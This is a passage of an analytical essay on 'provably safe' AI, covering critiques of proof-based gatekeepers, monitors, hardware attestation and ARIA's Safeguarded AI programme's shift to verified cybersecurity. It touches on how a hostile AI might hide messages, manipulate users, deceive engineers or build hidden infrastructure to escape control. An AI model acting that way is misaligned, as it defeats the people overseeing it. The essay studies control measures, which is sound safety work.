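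In their plan, neural networks discover useful knowledge and methods, but people mostly deploy ordinary programs that carry their own proofs. Hardware will not run a program without a valid proof. They give the example of a terrorist who wants to release a new virus. The AI that designs molecules would produce only those proved safe for humans, the processors would not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesizer would not make the sequence, and the drones would not take off.

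One argument for the proposal is that even a superhuman system can't prove a false theorem. The program that checks a proof can also be very small. A checker for the proof language Metamath, for example, has about 300 lines of Python. Training a model to behave well, by contrast, makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't rule it out, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main argument that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI uses Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way.

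This is right for a closed machine with a complete description, since one could in principle check every state. But, as with model checking, there may be far too many states to search, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody has proved it, and an attacker may fail to find an existing flaw.

The argument is weaker for the physical world. A property may lack a proof there because the axioms don't settle whether it holds, just as the handbook's rules didn't settle the question for an employee who hadn't mentioned their length of service. Even when there is a proof, it protects people only if the axioms describe the world accurately.

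Tegmark and Omohundro also shift between claiming that only a proof can *guarantee* safety, which is nearly true by definition, and claiming that nothing else can keep advanced AI under control, which is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't support. Bridges, for example, became safe without proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas modern bridges fail at a rate below 0.4% per decade. They credit a deeper theory of engineering for the improvement, but that theory gives estimates, to which engineers add generous margins.

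In a later reply to Ammann's critics, Omohundro made the more modest claim that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. The long record of security holes in unverified software supports this. The claim is a reason to seek proofs where possible, but it doesn't show that they are always possible.

### Modelling what nobody can predict

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed critique. Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the world is only as reliable as the translation of the world into symbols.

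Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but the tool didn't cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

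Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, knowing only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Specialists call this sound overapproximation, and the battery example relied on it too. Such a model also doesn't require a complete measurement of the starting conditions, which was another of Dickson's demands.

If the world stops matching the model, a monitor can detect this and switch to a backup. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which was trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, but it was accurate enough for the robot to beat many human players.

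Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, attended the workshop where the proposal took shape and turned down co-authorship. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls the idea that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". He also says that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

Every guarantee in the proposal for guaranteed safe AI depends on conditions, and a monitor can check whether they still hold. But monitoring helps only if there is time to recover after the monitor raises an alarm. Operators can correct a power grid that is drifting towards its limits, for example, but an alarm comes too late for someone who has already taken the wrong drug.

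Whether an overapproximation is useful depends on the system. For the batteries, a range of 4 gigawatts was narrow enough to leave the AI some freedom. Human behavior is harder to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them. But after a long conversation with a persuasive chatbot, that set has to include almost any action, so the proof fails even for harmless chatbots. Ammann accepts this and says the approach isn't promising for chatbots.

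She proposes limiting what a hostile AI can communicate, since it might manipulate its users. If a gatekeeper accepts only an answer that is provably the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which leaves little room for a hidden message. The grid operator could arrange this by requiring the cheapest safe battery setting, with a fixed rule for ties. But a thousand-line program has countless correct versions, so for most programming work the gatekeeper would need a looser limit.

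Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. This doesn't follow, because a proof of safety has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one. The AI's own model of the world may also be encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can audit.

### Writing down what counts as harm

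Even a perfect model of the world wouldn't determine which outcomes are bad. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that they can't fully specify "never gives harmful advice". Whether advice is harmful depends on the listener, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute, such as a ban on certain words, leaves a gap between the specification and its intended meaning that a capable system may exploit.

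They recommend narrower rules that are sufficient for safety without being necessary. The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the choice of rule:

| Rule for the synthesizer | What a proof would need |
|---|---|
| Make nothing that could harm people | A model of human bodies and of everything anyone might do with the DNA |
| Make nothing that lets a virus enter human cells | A model of how viral proteins interact with proteins on the surface of human cells |
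| Make only sequences on an approved list | A comparison of two texts |

Dickson criticizes the broadest rule by pointing out that in 2022, scientists could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A commenter on Dickson's essay said that nobody had proposed such a simulation and that the criticism was partly a straw man. Ammann defends a rule about cell entry that would also block some useful gene therapies, a loss she accepts for the sake of a safe approximation. Omohundro says he and Tegmark had in mind a list drawn up by a biosafety board.

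The narrower rules are more realistic but guarantee less. A sequence that can't infect people might still destroy a crop. With the approved list, the proof shows only that the machine follows the list, and the board still has to judge correctly which sequences are safe. Dickson's criticism is better founded than his critics allow, because Tegmark and Omohundro did write that the design AI would need proof that a molecule was safe for humans.

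The same difficulty exists in software. A commenter on Dickson's essay asks how anyone could prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, when each request it sends might look harmless. The proof would need the code of every system the program could reach. Proving that the database withstands all requests is far more manageable, because its developers know what it should do.

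Robin Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is a weak objection in practice, because the core problem that SMT solvers handle is also NP-complete, and they solve large examples every day. The lack of an agreed definition of harm is a bigger obstacle, and faster computers won't remove it.

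### Which machine the proof describes

A buyer who receives a DNA synthesizer with a valid proof still has to check that the proof describes the machine they received. Dickson notes that the machine's circuits may differ from the design because of a defect or a hidden back door. Checking could require taking the machine apart, and would have to continue for as long as it was in use. Users of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything.

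Ammann answers that a chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign a statement about which program it is running, so a forged or altered program would lack a valid signature. Tamper sensors could erase the key if someone opened the device.

This helps, but it requires trusting the chip, its manufacturer and its sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Ammann's 2026 thesis still lists the link between a proof and the actual system among the problems that need further work. So Dickson is right that a certificate for a physical machine can't be as easy to check as a theorem. The certificate is still useful, because an attacker who has to open a sealed chip has a much harder job than one who only has to send a message over the internet.

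### ARIA's change of course

Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He expected it to be good at finding proofs, but thought the hard part was modelling and specification, which only a superhuman system might solve, and that by then it would be too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models and look for surprising consequences, while people kept control of the final version.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which lasts from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers.

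The programme had three strands: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects in the tools strand, which were to produce a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. In April 2025, nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had reserved £18 million for a non-profit organization that would train AI for the whole process.

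ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, and spent the money on the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He expected general models to soon have most of the skills that the special system was meant to learn, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no applicant.

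In early 2026 Ammann became director and Dalrymple an adviser. ARIA also dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids. The round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than an open-ended chat service. This plan assumed that the most dangerous models might stay out of public hands, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann also argues in a thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity.

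ARIA has reported little so far about guarantees for physical systems. Its most detailed example is a team working on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses, and it is still building and testing its system with industrial partners. ARIA has not yet reported a deployed AI controller with the kind of guarantee the programme first promised.

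The change of course is evidence against the original timetable, but it doesn't show that such a controller is impossible, because ARIA dropped the larger demonstrations before trying them. Dickson underestimated how soon AI would make proofs easy to produce, since the work on Signal and the 123 libraries needed no superhuman general intelligence. But the effort that Andrews and Zhang's agents spent correcting their copy of Python lends some support to his point about modelling.

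A gatekeeper restrains only those who install one, which also counts against the claim that proof is the only path to safety. Tegmark and Omohundro saw this problem, so they wanted hardware that won't run uncertified programs. That would require worldwide rules and control over processors that people already own. If countries don't agree to this, people will need other protections, whatever mathematicians can prove.

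### Securing the software around the AI

ARIA now aims to prove that important software can withstand attack, which requires no model of society or definition of harm. In the earlier HACMS programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 kernel held up against expert attackers on real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. The obstacle was the labour that verification required, which AI has now greatly reduced.

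By late 2026, ARIA had put £22 million into eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Another call for proposals was open. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives a budget of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and ARIA has a separate partner attack each verified system. This is a sensible test, since a successful attack would expose a missing assumption that a proof checker can't detect.

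Supporters have a strong argument for this use. AI that finds bugs helps attackers as well as defenders, and an attacker needs only one bug that the defenders missed. A proof can remove a whole class of bugs at once. Better security also makes the AI model harder to steal, which matters because a company's safeguards are of little use once a thief runs a copy elsewhere. And a verified sandbox could keep an agent from accessing files or networks without permission, even if nobody understands the agent's reasoning.

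Critics of the larger proposal mostly support software verification. Dickson wants more code verification for power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks replacing generally capable AI with verified tools would be uncompetitive.

Omohundro told Dickson's readers that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. One reader objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro called this potentially a huge problem, and said that his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. Verified software is useful long before such an infrastructure exists, but it protects only the systems that use it.

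Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a firewall proved to accept only authenticated commands. Power grids and air traffic control once used private wires but now send many of their commands over the internet. The firewall would stop an attacker from forging a command, however capable the attacker's AI was, but it would still let through a real command from an engineer whom the AI had deceived.
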